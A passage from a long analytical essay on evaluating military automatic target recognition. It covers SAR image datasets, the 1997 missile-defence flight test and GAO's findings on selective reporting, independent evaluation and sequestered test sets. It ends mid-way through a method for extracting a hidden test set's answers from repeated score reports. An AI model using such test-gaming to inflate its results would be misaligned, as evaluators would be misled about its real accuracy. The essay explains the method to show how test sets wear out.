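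A buyer could not have used the matched test to pick the best recognizer for new conditions. ViT, another network for photographs, ranked last on the random split, with 76.4 percent, but first on new headings. HDANet ranked first on new scenes but fifth on the random split.

*On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset* (Milligan, 2026), a smaller study and a work in progress from an AAAI symposium, reports a more dramatic result but is weaker evidence. Its network scored 93 percent on MSTAR and 41 percent on data that Milligan describes as derived from ATRNet-STAR, where targets were off-centre and rotated. He concludes that MSTAR is good for learning to build recognizers but poor for validating them.

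That conclusion is sensible, but the 41 percent is hard to interpret. Milligan's second table lists the ten military vehicle types of MSTAR, while ATRNet-STAR, as Liu and colleagues describe it, has only civilian vehicles. Milligan also credits the dataset to a 2020 Air Force report, not to Liu and colleagues. He says he tested the same trained network in both cases, yet his MSTAR results omit four of the ten types, including the T-72. The second set may consist of altered MSTAR images. Until he clarifies this, the result at most suggests that some networks depend on a centred target.

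### Wider data, simulation and adaptation

Developers can reasonably reply to all of these results that they could train on more angles. The first row of the table supports them. When the training images included all four depression angles, every heading and both bands, the best network scored 96.4 percent on 40 types. That score is probably somewhat inflated, because a random split puts very similar views in both the training and test sets, but it suggests that networks can learn the differences between angles.

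Collecting the images is the hard part. Eight people spent six months gathering the ATRNet-STAR data, and 14 labellers and two inspectors spent about four more months annotating it. They could hire the vehicles and park them as they wished, which an air force cannot do with an adversary's missile launchers. According to the report on Simpson's remarks, the military may also have a great deal of overhead imagery but very little from other viewpoints, because those had not been useful on the battlefield. Adding data also brings diminishing returns. When Liu and colleagues combined the ATRNet-STAR and MSTAR types in a further experiment, accuracy fell linearly with the logarithm of the training set's size. Each doubling of the data therefore adds about the same number of points, but requires twice as many new images as the one before.

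Simulation avoids the need to find the vehicle, but someone must still know its shape in detail. The model-based recognizers that Keydel and colleagues favoured rely on simulation and need no retraining for a new angle. The formulas above suit this approach because they apply as well to 45 degrees as to 17. However, Liu and colleagues note that existing simulated images differ from measured ones in their clutter, in the echoes from the vehicle and in speckle, the grainy noise of radar images. Simulation can evidently still replace many real images, since Flynn and colleagues' networks, which learned from simulated images and 250 real ones, got 86 percent of the listed targets right.

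The third option is to adapt a network pretrained on a broad range of radar images. Shaya also tested one such network, SARATR-X, which has the same design as HiViT, another of the ten recognizers. Comparing the two gives a rough measure of what radar pretraining adds.

| What differed | HiViT | SARATR-X | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (random split) | 86.8% | 96.4% | 9.6 |
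| Radar band | 70.7% | 89.2% | 18.5 |
| Polarization | 67.1% | 84.6% | 17.5 |
| Depression angle (30°, 45° and 60° together) | 31.4% | 39.9% | 8.5 |
| Heading | 22.8% | 26.4% | 3.6 |
| Scene | 15.8% | 19.5% | 3.7 |

Pretraining recovers much of the performance lost when the band or polarization changes, but little of what is lost when the angle changes. Liu and colleagues write that they "have not found a good method" for changes of scene and angle. They had more success when they gave networks a few examples from the new setting. Pretraining on ATRNet-STAR helped networks learn other sets of vehicles and aircraft from only five images per type, although it made little difference for ships. To use this approach, a unit would need five labelled pictures of each target from the new angle, so the problem of access remains on a smaller scale.

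An air force could instead use the recognizer only at angles close to those in its training data, and a narrow test would be fair for that narrow use. But this restricts where the aircraft can look. An aircraft at an altitude of 10 kilometres sees the ground at 15 degrees from a horizontal distance of 37.3 kilometres and at 17 degrees from 32.7, so the strip between them is less than five kilometres wide. Searching a strip 20 kilometres wide would require every angle from 15 to 30 degrees. The enemy would still decide which way the vehicles in the strip faced.

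## How results were selected and reported

The score can still change after a trial ends, even though the weather, targets and viewing angles are fixed by then. Some of the developer's recordings are spoiled, and someone has to decide which runs count and which parts of each recording are usable. Someone also chooses the words that describe the result.

### From a recording to a headline

Suppose a team flies a recognizer past a target 20 times, and it finds the target 12 times, or 60 percent. The engineers discover that the sensor was too hot in five of the eight failures. They can fix that fault before anyone buys the system, so they leave out those five runs and report 12 successes in 15, or 80 percent.

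Leaving out runs with a faulty sensor is reasonable, but the engineers only looked for the fault in the runs that failed. If the sensor was also too hot in five of the successful runs, the score with a healthy sensor is 7 out of 10, or 70 percent. They could have avoided the error by writing a rule before the first flight, such as discarding every run, successful or not, in which the sensor exceeds a certain temperature.

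Reporting only the best of several whole tests also raises the score. If a recognizer is right 80 percent of the time, its scores on sets of 50 images will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50), or 5.7 percentage points. The best of ten such tests will average about 89 percent, which is 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate. A developer who shows a sponsor only that test is reporting a real result, but one that overstates the recognizer's accuracy by about 9 points on average.

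A contractor gains from a good result because the sponsor may pay for the next phase or choose its design over a competitor's. The government office running the program also gains, since a poor result can delay the program or cost it money. The officials who check a contractor's claim may therefore want it to be true as much as the contractor does. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operational Testing Performed on Weapons Systems* (1996), the services sent at least 4 of 15 systems into operational tests with significant known limitations, partly because they felt they had to keep the programs moving. The Air Force replied that schedules, not readiness, were driving tests, and blamed the influence of program managers, users and funding.

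### A warhead among decoys

A 1997 missile defence test shows these choices in unusual detail because a fraud lawsuit led outsiders to examine them. The Pentagon wanted an interceptor that would destroy warheads above the atmosphere by flying into them. An enemy missile could release decoys along with its warhead, and in space a light balloon travels on the same path as a heavy warhead. The interceptor's final stage, called the kill vehicle, therefore needed target recognition software to tell warheads from decoys.

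By 1997 Boeing North American and Hughes, which later became part of Raytheon, were competing to build the kill vehicle. TRW, a subcontractor, wrote Boeing's recognition software. In June 1997, in Integrated Flight Test 1A, a rocket carried Boeing's infrared sensor into space to observe a group of objects without trying to hit any of them.

The details come from two audits that GAO published on the same day in 2002, both with the main title *Missile Defense*. The audit for Senator Charles Grassley and Representative Howard Berman reviews the allegations of a former TRW engineer. The audit for Representative Edward Markey covers the results and limitations of the flight and the decoys in later tests.

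The test missile released nine objects: a mock warhead, two rigid replicas of it, a smaller replica and five balloons of three sizes. The platform that carried them was also likely to appear in the sensor's view, which made ten. The sensor recorded how much infrared each object gave off over time. After the flight, TRW's software measured certain features of each signal and compared them with reference data, the features TRW expected each type of object to show. It then ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead. TRW reported that the mock warhead came first.

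Before the flight, TRW had run 1,000 simulations to predict the features of the objects the sensor would see. Good predictions required knowing what the objects were, and when and from where the sensor would see them. This was closed-set scoring, in which the software only had to choose from a short list of known objects. A random guess among ten objects would be right one time in ten, so the correct answer is some evidence that the software worked. But it is a single result from one flight, and reanalysing the same signals could not provide a second independent result.

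### A hot sensor and a third of the signals

The sensor did not work as intended. An obstruction in the cooling system's gas flow left its detectors 20 to 30 percent hotter than planned. The power supply added electrical noise, which the processing turned into false objects. The rocket also turned more slowly than the kill vehicle the software was designed for, so the software sometimes removed a target's signal along with the background noise.

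Boeing and the program office had known about the cooling and power problems, and Boeing had decided before the flight not to judge the sensor by most of its own requirements. That decision was reasonable for an early experiment. Program officials told GAO that the flight was meant to reduce risk in later tests, not to show that the sensor met requirements or to decide a contract.

Boeing and TRW reported that the sensor had exceeded the required detection range and met the required detection probability, but that its false alarm rate was more than 200 times the limit. Boeing's specification for range required the sensor to achieve all three at once, so the two good results mean little without the third. Boeing's chief scientist told GAO that the sensor had observed the objects too briefly for anyone to determine its detection probability accurately.

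The range claim is just as hard to interpret. The contractors said the sensor detected the target at 107 percent of the specified range, but a revised report said it detected the target at only about two thirds of the "nominal" range. Boeing's engineers explained that the nominal range is what a sensor working as designed would achieve. Both statements can be true if the nominal range is about 1.6 times the specified one (1.07 ÷ 0.67), but neither company could give GAO a document showing what the nominal range was.

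Program officials decided just before the launch to use the flight's data to assess TRW's recognition software, although the tools for doing so were not ready. This left little time to agree on which data would count. The version of the software meant for the kill vehicle could not yet track objects, so a Boeing engineer tracked them by hand, and TRW ran a ground version on the resulting signals. Hand tracking removed a difficult part of the real task, because the many false alarms could have overwhelmed an automatic tracker.

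TRW's analysis used only about a third of the signals the sensor collected from the objects. Most of the unused signals came from the early part of the flight, when the sensor's temperature was fluctuating and signals dropped out. TRW had designed its software to abandon an object if no new data arrived for a certain time, so the gaps would have forced it to start again. Boeing therefore concentrated on the signals collected after the temperature settled. This made the test a fair check of whether the software could pick out the warhead when the sensor worked steadily, a narrower question than whether it had done so in this flight.

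The omission of the last seconds is harder to explain. The reviewers who examined the software said that TRW had stopped when objects began to leave the sensor's view, but GAO found that TRW had also left out several seconds before that point. Boeing said instead that the images had blurred as the sensor flew past the objects. This would not happen in a real interception, because the kill vehicle would keep approaching the target. GAO could not confirm that TRW had used all the unblurred signals.

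A later analysis added a few more seconds of data. In those seconds, the software began to rank one of the decoys higher, although the mock warhead stayed first. The contractors did not present the rest of the timeline, so GAO could not tell whether it contained more usable data or whether a decoy would have ranked first.

TRW told GAO that engineers had run a new version of the software on a larger set of signals shortly before the main report in August 1997, and that this version also selected the mock warhead. GAO found no such analysis in that report.

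### What the contractors disclosed, and when

The contractors described the flight in four documents over seven and a half months. The table shows when they first put each point in writing.

| Date | First put in writing |
| --- | --- |
| August 13, 1997 | The software had distinguished the mock warhead from the decoys. |
| August 22, 1997 | The test was a "success" and the sensor's performance "excellent". The sensor ran too hot, its power supply was noisy, it lost data during the rocket's slow turns, and it had a high false alarm rate. |
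| December 11, 1997 | The sensor's detection probability was lower than expected. The software had little confidence in its identification of two objects, and one object rose sharply in its ranking late in the flight. An attempt to calibrate the sensor in flight gave inconsistent results. |
| April 1, 1998 | The recognition result used about a third of the target signals, and TRW had cut the reference data to match. A module meant to fill gaps in the signals had not worked as designed. |

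The August 22 report described the sensor's problems in the main text, but its summary still called the performance "excellent." GAO asked Boeing why it had used that word for a sensor that ran hot, was noisy and detected many false targets. Boeing replied that it knew of no other sensor that could have produced any useful data in those conditions. That may be true, and an engineer could reasonably admire the sensor for it, but someone who read only the summary would probably think the sensor had worked as intended.

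The April document answered questions from the project office, its technical adviser and criminal investigators about the August report. Project officials told GAO that the contractors had already explained all the problems at meetings in late August 1997, but neither side could produce a record of this.

GAO concluded that the contractors had disclosed the key results and limitations, and that their reports, taken together, let the project office understand the test. It criticised words such as "success" and "excellent" because different readers could interpret them differently. The deputy project manager said that his office had not passed the contractors' oral account of the problems to others in the department because his office was responsible for the Boeing contract. The office regarded the problems as normal for an early test and easy to correct. The office that ran the program therefore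 knew about the problems, but the officials who had to decide how much to rely on the program may not have.

Oversight was also looser than usual because two companies were competing, and the project office avoided giving either one more help than the other. Its deputy manager told GAO that the office relied on "insight" rather than oversight. The office left Boeing to oversee TRW, and Boeing said its contract required it to check only that TRW's analyses seemed reasonable. Federal law limits contractors' involvement in operational tests, but this was an early research flight, and the contractors did the analysis themselves.

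### The engineer and the professor

Nira Schwartz joined TRW as a senior engineer in September 1995 and helped evaluate the Extended Kalman Filter Feature Extractor, an addition to the recognition software meant to measure further features of each object's signal. In February 1996 she told the company that the tool could not extract the features of various objects an enemy missile might release, and demanded that TRW inform its customer and the Defense Department. TRW fired her in March, and in April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over a fraudulent claim and keep a share of any money recovered.

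Schwartz filed her first complaint, which concerned the filter, more than a year before Integrated Flight Test 1A. TRW removed the filter from its software in October 1996, saying that the kill vehicle's computer lacked the speed and memory for it and that the basic software would be adequate without it. Schwartz later amended the suit to allege that TRW had misled the government about the basic software too, and that its reports on the flight were false. She also alleged that TRW had left out the final seconds because the software had chosen a decoy during that time.

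The first outside check of the filter partly supported her. In November 1996 Nichols Research Corporation, the project office's technical adviser, concluded that the filter was unlikely to improve the software because it needed to know a lot about a signal in advance and was sensitive to noise. Nichols had built its own copy of the filter from incomplete documents. After Nichols talked to TRW's engineers and changed the copy in 1998, the filter worked well against the simple threats expected in the near term. Nichols's engineers told GAO that they did not fully understand why the change had helped.

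The Justice Department decided in March 1999 not to join the suit. It relied mainly on two technical reviews and also considered a letter from the Army command that held the contract. The Army did not regard the bills for TRW's work as false claims. It cited the reviews and added that a research contract of this kind required only the contractor's "best efforts". Justice's decision therefore does not establish that TRW's account of the flight was accurate. Schwartz was still pursuing the case without the department when GAO reported in 2002.

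Theodore Postol, a professor at MIT, made a broader accusation in a May 2000 letter to the White House. He claimed that his own analysis of the flight showed no differences that the sensor could have used to tell the warhead from the other objects. He also accused the program office and its contractors of tampering with the data, and the office of hiding the sensor's weakness by planning fewer decoys for later tests. GAO reported that nobody had independently verified the contractors' claim that the objects could be told apart. Mike Munn, a former chief scientist for missile defence at Lockheed, told GAO that a warhead and decoys probably look different in infrared, but that it may not yet be possible to predict the differences.

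The first three interception attempts, in 1999 and 2000, used a mock warhead and one large balloon instead of the nine objects originally planned for the first two. Program officials said they were following an expert panel's advice to show that they could hit a simple target before adding decoys. One high-ranking official objected that the system needed a fuller test. Raytheon, whose kill vehicle flew in these tests, also wanted all nine objects, while Boeing and TRW recommended four. There was a sound engineering reason to start with a simple target, but hits in such tests would show very little about target recognition.

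### If the objects deployed as expected

Nichols was also the first to evaluate the basic software. It checked the code line by line and ran 48 simulated scenarios, 45 of which met Boeing's requirement. Nichols warned that the simulated threats were simple and that it had given the software perfect information about what the warhead and decoys would look like. It did not test the software against the mix of decoys in Integrated Flight Test 1A. That mix was more complex than anything the contract required the software to handle, which supports the contractors in one respect.

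An investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective about a program it worked for, so the program office requested another review from the Phase One Engineering Team, a standing advisory group that draws on federally funded research centres. Two of the five scientists chosen came from Lincoln Laboratory, two from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one from the Aerospace Corporation. In January 1999 they reported that the software had weaknesses but was well designed and worked properly, and they reproduced TRW's result for the flight. Officials of the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society told GAO that the members were "insiders" who were unlikely to be very critical of the program. The program official who had requested the review said he wanted people who already understood the subject.

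The data the team examined limit its conclusion more than its membership does. The team wrote its own version of the main parts of TRW's software and ran it on the same third of the signals that TRW had used, which Boeing and then TRW had already processed. For reference data, it used 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations. This test could have exposed a mistake in TRW's later calculations, but not a mistake in the processing of the raw signals, and it could not have shown what would have happened with the other two thirds. A team member defended this by saying that Schwartz had not accused the contractors of tampering with the raw data or using the wrong reference data. GAO judged that neither review had definitively proved or disproved TRW's claim.

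The team also predicted that the software would choose the correct target in Integrated Flight Test 3, an interception attempt then planned for Boeing's vehicle, if all the objects deployed as expected. That condition mattered because the team considered the software fragile, meaning it was unlikely to work well unless the reference data closely matched what the sensor saw. The team expected a close match in the third test because the sensor had already seen the proposed targets in Integrated Flight Test 1A, and engineers could use those recorded signals to improve the reference data.

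In Integrated Flight Test 1A, one of the program's own medium balloons inflated only partly and ended up in the wrong place, and the small replica moved differently than expected. Boeing and TRW cited these problems to argue for flying fewer decoys. An enemy would have no reason to tell the defenders which objects it would release or how they would move, and could change both after learning how the software worked.

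TRW also adjusted its model after the flight. According to the December 1997 charts, the company changed the program that generated the reference data after the software had begun to favour another object near the end. With the new reference data, the software gave the mock warhead more weight and selected it. Engineers are supposed to learn from tests in this way, but the same signals could no longer independently check the change. A new flight could have done so, but by then Boeing had taken charge of the whole system and chosen Raytheon's kill vehicle, which flew in the third test instead. The Pentagon stopped funding Boeing's vehicle in mid-2000, so TRW's software never underwent the test that the team had predicted it would pass.

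### Audits of weapon testing in general

One flight can't show how common selective reporting is. Auditors have examined larger groups of weapons, but they mostly reviewed operational tests, which the services' own test agencies run, rather than contractor demonstrations.

GAO's *Weapon Performance* (1986) counted the problems described in 63 reports on operational testing that GAO and other bodies had issued since 1970.

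| Problem | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Production approved before operational testing had started or finished | 41 |
| Test did not realistically reproduce operating conditions | 32 |
| Test resources limited or unavailable | 27 |
| Objectives, criteria or plans unclear, incomplete or missing | 25 |
| Test report incomplete, out of date or inaccurate | 22 |

The counts add up to 147, so many of the reports evidently described several problems. GAO also counted 36 cases in which the reported results were inconclusive, questionable, optimistic or misleading. GAO drew these figures from audits, not from a random sample of tests, and auditors tend to examine programs that already worry someone, so the figures do not show that half of all weapons had unrealistic tests.

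GAO also examined six recently deployed weapons, two from each service, that had previously interested Congress. None was an image recognizer. The Army had found that a rocket launcher's ammunition trailer tipped over when fully loaded and towed at normal speed, but its report did not explain the problem adequately, and an official reading it might not have realised how serious it was.

Two years later, Chelimsky reported on the six weapons that included LANTIRN. Her team had chosen them from ten eligible systems because they had recently reached full production and had similar missions. All six had to find targets, and one was the Tomahawk with its scene matcher. This is the closest that any of these audits came to recognizers. The test agencies' findings tended to overstate how well the weapons were likely to perform in combat. Every report to Congress from the Pentagon's test office that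 the team reviewed contained incomplete or inaccurate statements, and most contained both. These statements consistently made the weapons and their tests look better than the facts warranted. Carelessness alone is an unlikely explanation, because careless mistakes would sometimes make a weapon look worse.

In 1996 the Department of Defense Inspector General found that the services had not adequately assessed the effect of test limitations for any of the 15 systems reviewed. The audit's executive summary does not explain how the auditors chose the systems, so the finding may not apply to other programs. The 15 included a torpedo upgrade, a training aircraft and a satellite communications system. The one most similar to a target recognition system was probably an F-16 system that helps missiles find enemy radars by their signals.

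The services usually listed their tests' limitations but often did not explain what caused them or how they affected the results. The Army tested an intelligence system without electronic jamming and gave no reason for leaving it out. Its planners expected jamming to be widespread on future battlefields, and most of the communication links in the test used equipment that jamming could disrupt. The Air Force planned to test the F-16 system mostly in high desert because of cost, and acknowledged that results might differ elsewhere. The inspector general thought it should also have tested in conditions like those of a likely war.

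The Pentagon's test director disagreed with the recommendation to approve test plans and reports only when they adequately assessed the tests' limitations. He said the existing ones had not denied decision-makers essential information. He had a point, since the reports usually included the limitations and an expert could work out what they implied. Many limitations were also unavoidable, because enemy weapons were scarce and test ranges had safety rules. But most officials who vote on a weapon's budget are not experts on radar jamming or torpedoes, and they would need someone to explain the implications.

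In 1991, inspectors asked test directors why their reports hardly discussed the effects of limitations. The directors said their informal guidance was to present results "as positively as possible" and to avoid negative statements that a weapon's opponents could use.

These audits contain little evidence about how often recognizer tests in particular went wrong, but they show favourable reporting by agencies the Pentagon had set up to be independent of the developers. Contractors reporting on their own demonstrations had stronger reasons to present results favourably, although nobody has measured how much difference this made.

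### Enthusiasm, omission and deception

Dougherty's panel considered over-enthusiasm natural in developers and expected it particularly with "new or proposed sensor technologies." Developers can be over-enthusiastic without being dishonest. Boeing's engineers may well have believed that their sensor was excellent, since it had produced usable data despite its faults. Reporting the measured and required false alarm rates instead of calling the sensor excellent would have corrected the impression.

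Omission is harder for a reader to notice, because every statement in the report may be true. In August 1997 TRW claimed that the software had distinguished the mock warhead, but did not disclose that the claim was based on a third of the signals. The company explained that its ground software could not process the full set in the 60 days it had for the report. That is a plausible reason for a partial analysis, but TRW could have disclosed the limitation in one more sentence. Similarly, Assault Breaker's five hits on five tanks is a true figure that leaves out the failures in earlier tests. Requiring every report to list all the runs and data collected, with the reason for each exclusion, would deal with most omissions without anyone having to judge the developer's motives.

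Schwartz and Postol both alleged deception, but proving it requires evidence that someone knew a statement would mislead and made it anyway. The contractors' later disclosures are evidence against a plan to hide the flight's problems, though the most important one came after investigators had asked questions. GAO did not accuse the contractors of fraud, but it lacked the resources to run the raw signals through TRW's software and said that it could not attest to the accuracy of the company's recognition claims.

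Nichols was better placed to do this analysis. It had already verified the code and obtained the raw signals from the flight, and its engineers told GAO that the analysis would take about two weeks once they had some missing information. Nichols had planned to do the work but dropped it for lack of resources.

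## Independent testing on data the developers had not seen

Nichols never ran its check of the missile flight because nobody had budgeted for it and no rule required it. An independent evaluation settles the funding and the requirement in advance. Someone other than the developer chooses the conditions, withholds the test data and calculates the score.

### From test design to score

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) runs the COMPASE centre, which has supported more than 50 programs with independent evaluations since 1999, according to its web page, *COMPASE*. The page also lists the steps in an evaluation. Evaluators decide which operating conditions the test must cover and how to measure performance. They plan where the targets will stand and how the sensor will view them, and they record the ground truth (what was really there). They then divide the images into a training set and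 a test set. After the developers deliver their software, the evaluators install it, check with the developers that it runs properly, test it and score the results.

Specialists call a test set sequestered when the developers never see it. Developers cannot tune a threshold to images they do not have. Fixing the rules in advance stops engineers from looking for sensor faults only in the runs that failed. Evaluators who run the software themselves find out whether it needs help, such as the hand tracking that a Boeing engineer did for TRW in 1997.

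A score for each condition is more useful than one overall score. Suppose a recognizer identifies 95 percent of vehicles in the open and 45 percent of partly hidden ones, and the test has 800 images of open vehicles and 200 of hidden ones. The overall score is 85 percent. A commander who expects three quarters of the enemy's vehicles to be hidden can weight the two scores accordingly:

0.25 × 95 + 0.75 × 45 = 57.5 percent

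The overall figure isn't enough for this calculation, but splitting the results makes each score less certain. AdaptSAPS, the Air Force test package that Wise and colleagues describe, runs "missions" of 120 images under one set of conditions and scores each quarter of a mission separately. Most missions contain 40 percent targets, so a quarter has about 12, and one more miss lowers the measured detection probability by about eight percentage points.

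### How the government evaluated MSTAR

MSTAR had its own evaluators from the start. DARPA paid for the program, and the Air Force's Wright Laboratory, a forerunner of AFRL, managed it. Contractors built the recognizer in six modules. Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1995), in *Feature and Extractor Evaluation Concepts for Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)*, worked out how to evaluate the module that measures image features, such as a target's length or its brightest points. They stressed that this was not the official plan, so the later evaluations may have differed in detail.

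Wright Laboratory had one team for developing algorithms and another for evaluating performance. Both the contractors and the government would test the contractors' work. Ross and colleagues expected the two teams' work to overlap considerably. The evaluation team might do little more than spot-check results, fill gaps, settle conflicting findings and run the tests that most needed independence. The laboratory and the contractors ERIM and SAIC also belonged to the group that would recommend features and supply the supporting analysis.

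The independent testers in this plan were therefore a separate team within the same program. This arrangement protects better against a contractor's enthusiasm than against the program office's wish to succeed, and TRW's flight test showed that the office's wish can matter as much. Insiders did have the advantage of knowing which modules and claims most needed a second look.

The plan sorted everything that shapes an image into three groups of factors:

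| Group | Meaning | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class factors | What the recognizer is trying to find out | Target type, heading |
| Known factors | What the user knows when the image arrives | Depression angle, squint angle |
| Noise factors | What nobody knows and the recognizer does not try to find out | Dents, sensor noise |

The evaluators would change one factor and measure how much a feature changed in response:

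sensitivity = change in feature ÷ change in factor

A good feature changes greatly with target type, barely with a dent, and predictably with depression angle. The software must also be able to measure it precisely enough. Length separates long vehicles from short ones, but Ross and colleagues noted that it is of little use if the measurement may be off by 20 feet. A factor can also belong to different groups at different stages of a single search. A tank's exact variant is noise when the recognizer is detecting tanks, but a class factor when it is identifying which tank it has found.

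They also proposed testing the software's confidence figures. Evaluators would collect the answers the software gave with, say, 80 to 90 percent confidence and count how many were right. If about 85 percent were right, the confidence figures were accurate. This test would have exposed the overconfident missile detector that Major General Simpson described only if the evaluators had included views from overhead.

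The MSTAR program held regular independent evaluations for three years. In *MSTAR evaluation methodology*, Ross and Mossing (1999) reported that the program now better understood which aspects of independence are critical and how an evaluation should follow from a program's goals and engineering. They also described refinements in how to define measures. These definitions can change a result considerably, as when an identification rate leaves out missed targets.

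The evaluations helped to develop two further concepts. Extensibility is how well a recognizer performs under conditions that its models cover but its training images do not. Scalability concerns the resources needed to make the system bigger, and Ross and colleagues had already grouped it in 1997 with efficiency and the ability to train on synthetic data. Both are more useful to a buyer than a more precise score on a test that matches the training conditions. A recognizer that scores 95 percent on ten targets may need far too much computing to handle a hundred.

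Government researchers Zelnio, Garber, Westerkamp and colleagues (1997) wrote that automatic target recognition had been solved only where the training data fully represented the test conditions. Separate evaluations on radar images withheld from the developers, which the Scientific Advisory Board summarized in 2005, support this. Recognizers from several developers gave consistent results, and all were poor at rejecting civilian vehicles. This consistency suggests that the weakness lay more in the methods and training data of the time than in one company's software.

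### When every researcher holds the test images

No independent evaluator runs the tests on the public MSTAR images. Researchers download the training and test images together, with their labels, then choose a network and test it themselves. They can try twenty settings and publish the one that does best on the test images. Most researchers would not consider this cheating, and readers cannot tell how many settings were tried.

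AdaptSAPS shows how little the Air Force could do to keep test data unseen once it had released them. The package feeds a recognizer one image at a time and removes the answer from each image's header, the block of text that describes it. But the images come from the public MSTAR set, and Wise and colleagues warned that the data were "completely unsequestered." The headers still gave the place and time of collection, so Wise and colleagues asked users not to let the software exploit what they knew about the MSTAR collections, and relied on them to comply.

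By early 2004 AFRL's data centre had a list of 150 papers that used the public MSTAR images. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), among the latest to use them, still calls them a key benchmark for academic research after three decades. Liu and colleagues attribute the preference for MSTAR partly to its quality. It has a balanced number of images for each target, varied imaging conditions and the full radar signal, while some other datasets keep only brightness. They add that data collected under such ideal conditions cannot show that the recognition problem is solved.

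Public data have benefits too. Anyone can repeat a published experiment, and Shaya and Li could find the background problem only because they had the images. If the images had been sequestered, only the evaluators could have found it.

In November 2000 a deputy under secretary of defense asked the ATR Working Group, a forum of government and industry specialists, to write guidelines for official "problem sets". *Problem set guidelines to facilitate ATR research, development, and performance assessments* (Merle, Reynolds and colleagues, 2002) describes sets that would contain training images, test images, the true answers, required experiments and a standard way to analyse them. Developers would receive one portion for development and another for testing themselves. The government would keep a sequestered portion to judge whether a recognizer was ready to move towards use. A large gap between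 the developers' own test results and the results on the sequestered portion would itself be a warning.

### Certifying recognizers before purchase

The problem sets were part of a wider effort. In 1997 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, reported on ATR, and the Pentagon set up a program to provide what its budget request called an "honest broker" assessment of the leading recognizers. The request, *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2002), put the cost at about $7.5 million a year. Officials reported that the first department-wide problem sets were ready in 2001, and AFRL led the first benchmarking exercise. Officials also planned to spend two years collecting data in varied terrain, seasons and weather, with the latest camouflage and several kinds of sensor, which would have answered many of the objections to MSTAR's flat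 grassland.

In 2005 Dougherty and his panel recommended that the Air Force set up an independent body to test and certify recognizers before it bought them, including those that only assist a human analyst. Their model was the Central Inertial Guidance Test Facility at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, which tested systems that work out a vehicle's position from its own measurements of acceleration and rotation. The panel argued that a single centre makes sense when a technology has become critical in war but few engineers yet know how to test it. The centre would apply the same criteria to every product, and the services would not each have to build the same expertise.

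The comparison is helpful but limited. A guidance system's errors depend on forces, vibration and temperature, which engineers can reproduce in a laboratory, and the true position is easy to establish. A recognizer's errors also depend on how the enemy parks, paints and hides its vehicles, so its certificate would have to specify the conditions it covered and would go out of date whenever the enemy changed its habits.

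The Air Force does not appear to have created a body with the power the panel wanted. The nearest thing is COMPASE, which is six years older than the proposal. AFRL lists its services as independent assessment, feedback to programs, judgements of how mature a technology is, community standards and help with collecting data. The list does not include certification or any requirement that purchases depend on the centre's findings.

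The centre is also closely tied to the field it assesses. According to AFRL's overview page, *COMPASE*, it collects, stores and distributes sensor data and runs the tests. This is efficient because the people who know the data best design the tests. But AFRL is also a leading developer of recognizers, so a certifying body inside the laboratory would sometimes have had to judge its colleagues' work. Dougherty's panel praised AFRL's ATR research and took advice from its staff.

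### What the law forbids

Congress requires part of this independence in section 4171 of title 10 of the US Code, formerly section 2399. A major defense program may not go beyond low-rate production until it completes initial operational testing, and the contractor's employees may not be involved in conducting that test. A company that helped develop the system also may not help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance. The Pentagon's test office may not hire such a company to advise it on the test unless the office's director finds in writing that enough has been done to ensure impartiality.

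Despite the ban, employees may take part to the extent that the department plans for them to operate, maintain or support the system in combat. This exception is sensible for a mechanic who will travel with the unit, but it could also bring the developer's engineers back into the test if they must retrain the recognizer whenever the enemy changes its vehicles.

The law does not cover contractor demonstrations, developmental tests or research programs, so it would not have applied to Assault Breaker's desert firings or to TRW's analysis of the 1997 flight. It also restricts who takes part in operational tests but not what data developers use. A contractor could stay away from the operational test, as the law requires, after training its recognizer on images from the same range. The independent military testers would then be testing the recognizer against a familiar background.

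### A smaller test office

The staff cut of May 2025 left the office that oversees these tests with nearly six programs on its oversight list for each authorized civilian post, up from about two. The comparison is rough because military staff and contractors also did some of the work, but shortening the list did not make up for the lost posts.

Evaluating AI takes specialists who can scrutinize a training set as well as observe a trial. In December 2024, five months before the cut, the department issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, calls for realistic developmental and operational testing against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures, and for further testing when the system changes. The directive does not set a minimum detection probability or maximum false alarm rate, or require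 sequestered images. Each program has to turn "realistic" into a list of test conditions, and the test office is the main outside check on that list for the programs it oversees.

Outsiders can no longer easily see how well independent testing works for AI-enabled systems, because the office's annual reports are no longer public. The officials' security concern is serious for recognizers, since an enemy who learns that one fails on vehicles under nets can hide its vehicles that way. But outsiders now have one less public source for checking a buyer's public claims about a recognizer.

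### Same range, same vehicles

Test images withheld from the developer can still show the same scenes as the training images. An honest evaluator who had withheld images from the training scenes of ATRNet-STAR would have certified the high score of Shaya's network, even though that score collapsed in new scenes.

The MSTAR collections show how easily this can happen. Wise and colleagues report that the Air Force gathered the public images near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. No vehicle in the public set appears at both sites, so a network that learned to tell Alabama's grass from Florida's could rule out some of the ten vehicle types without using any features of the vehicle. When the AdaptSAPS team divided the data into missions, they assumed that the collection an image came from was not a significant condition and did not separate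 the two sites. They had no strong reason to suspect otherwise in 2003.

The public set also has too few individual vehicles for independent testing. Of its 22 vehicles, eleven are T-72s, three are BMP-2s, and the other eight are each the only one of their type. Holding back half of the images of one bulldozer gives an evaluator hundreds of unseen images, but they all show the bulldozer used in training. An evaluator could train on some vehicles and test on others only for the T-72 and the BMP-2. Testing on new vehicles, new ground and a new season requires collecting new data, and the expense explains why so many test sets are simply images held back from the same collection as the training data.

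### What a score gives away

A hidden test set also wears out with use, because every score carries a little information about the answers. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 sequestered image chips, half showing targets, and reports only the percentage correct. A developer with no recognizer at all submits 100 sets of coin flips. Some score slightly above 50 percent by luck and some slightly below. The developer reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50 and then takes a majority vote of all 100 sets on each chip. If N is the number of chips and k the number of submissions, the vote will be right on a share of about

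Φ(√(2k ÷ πN))

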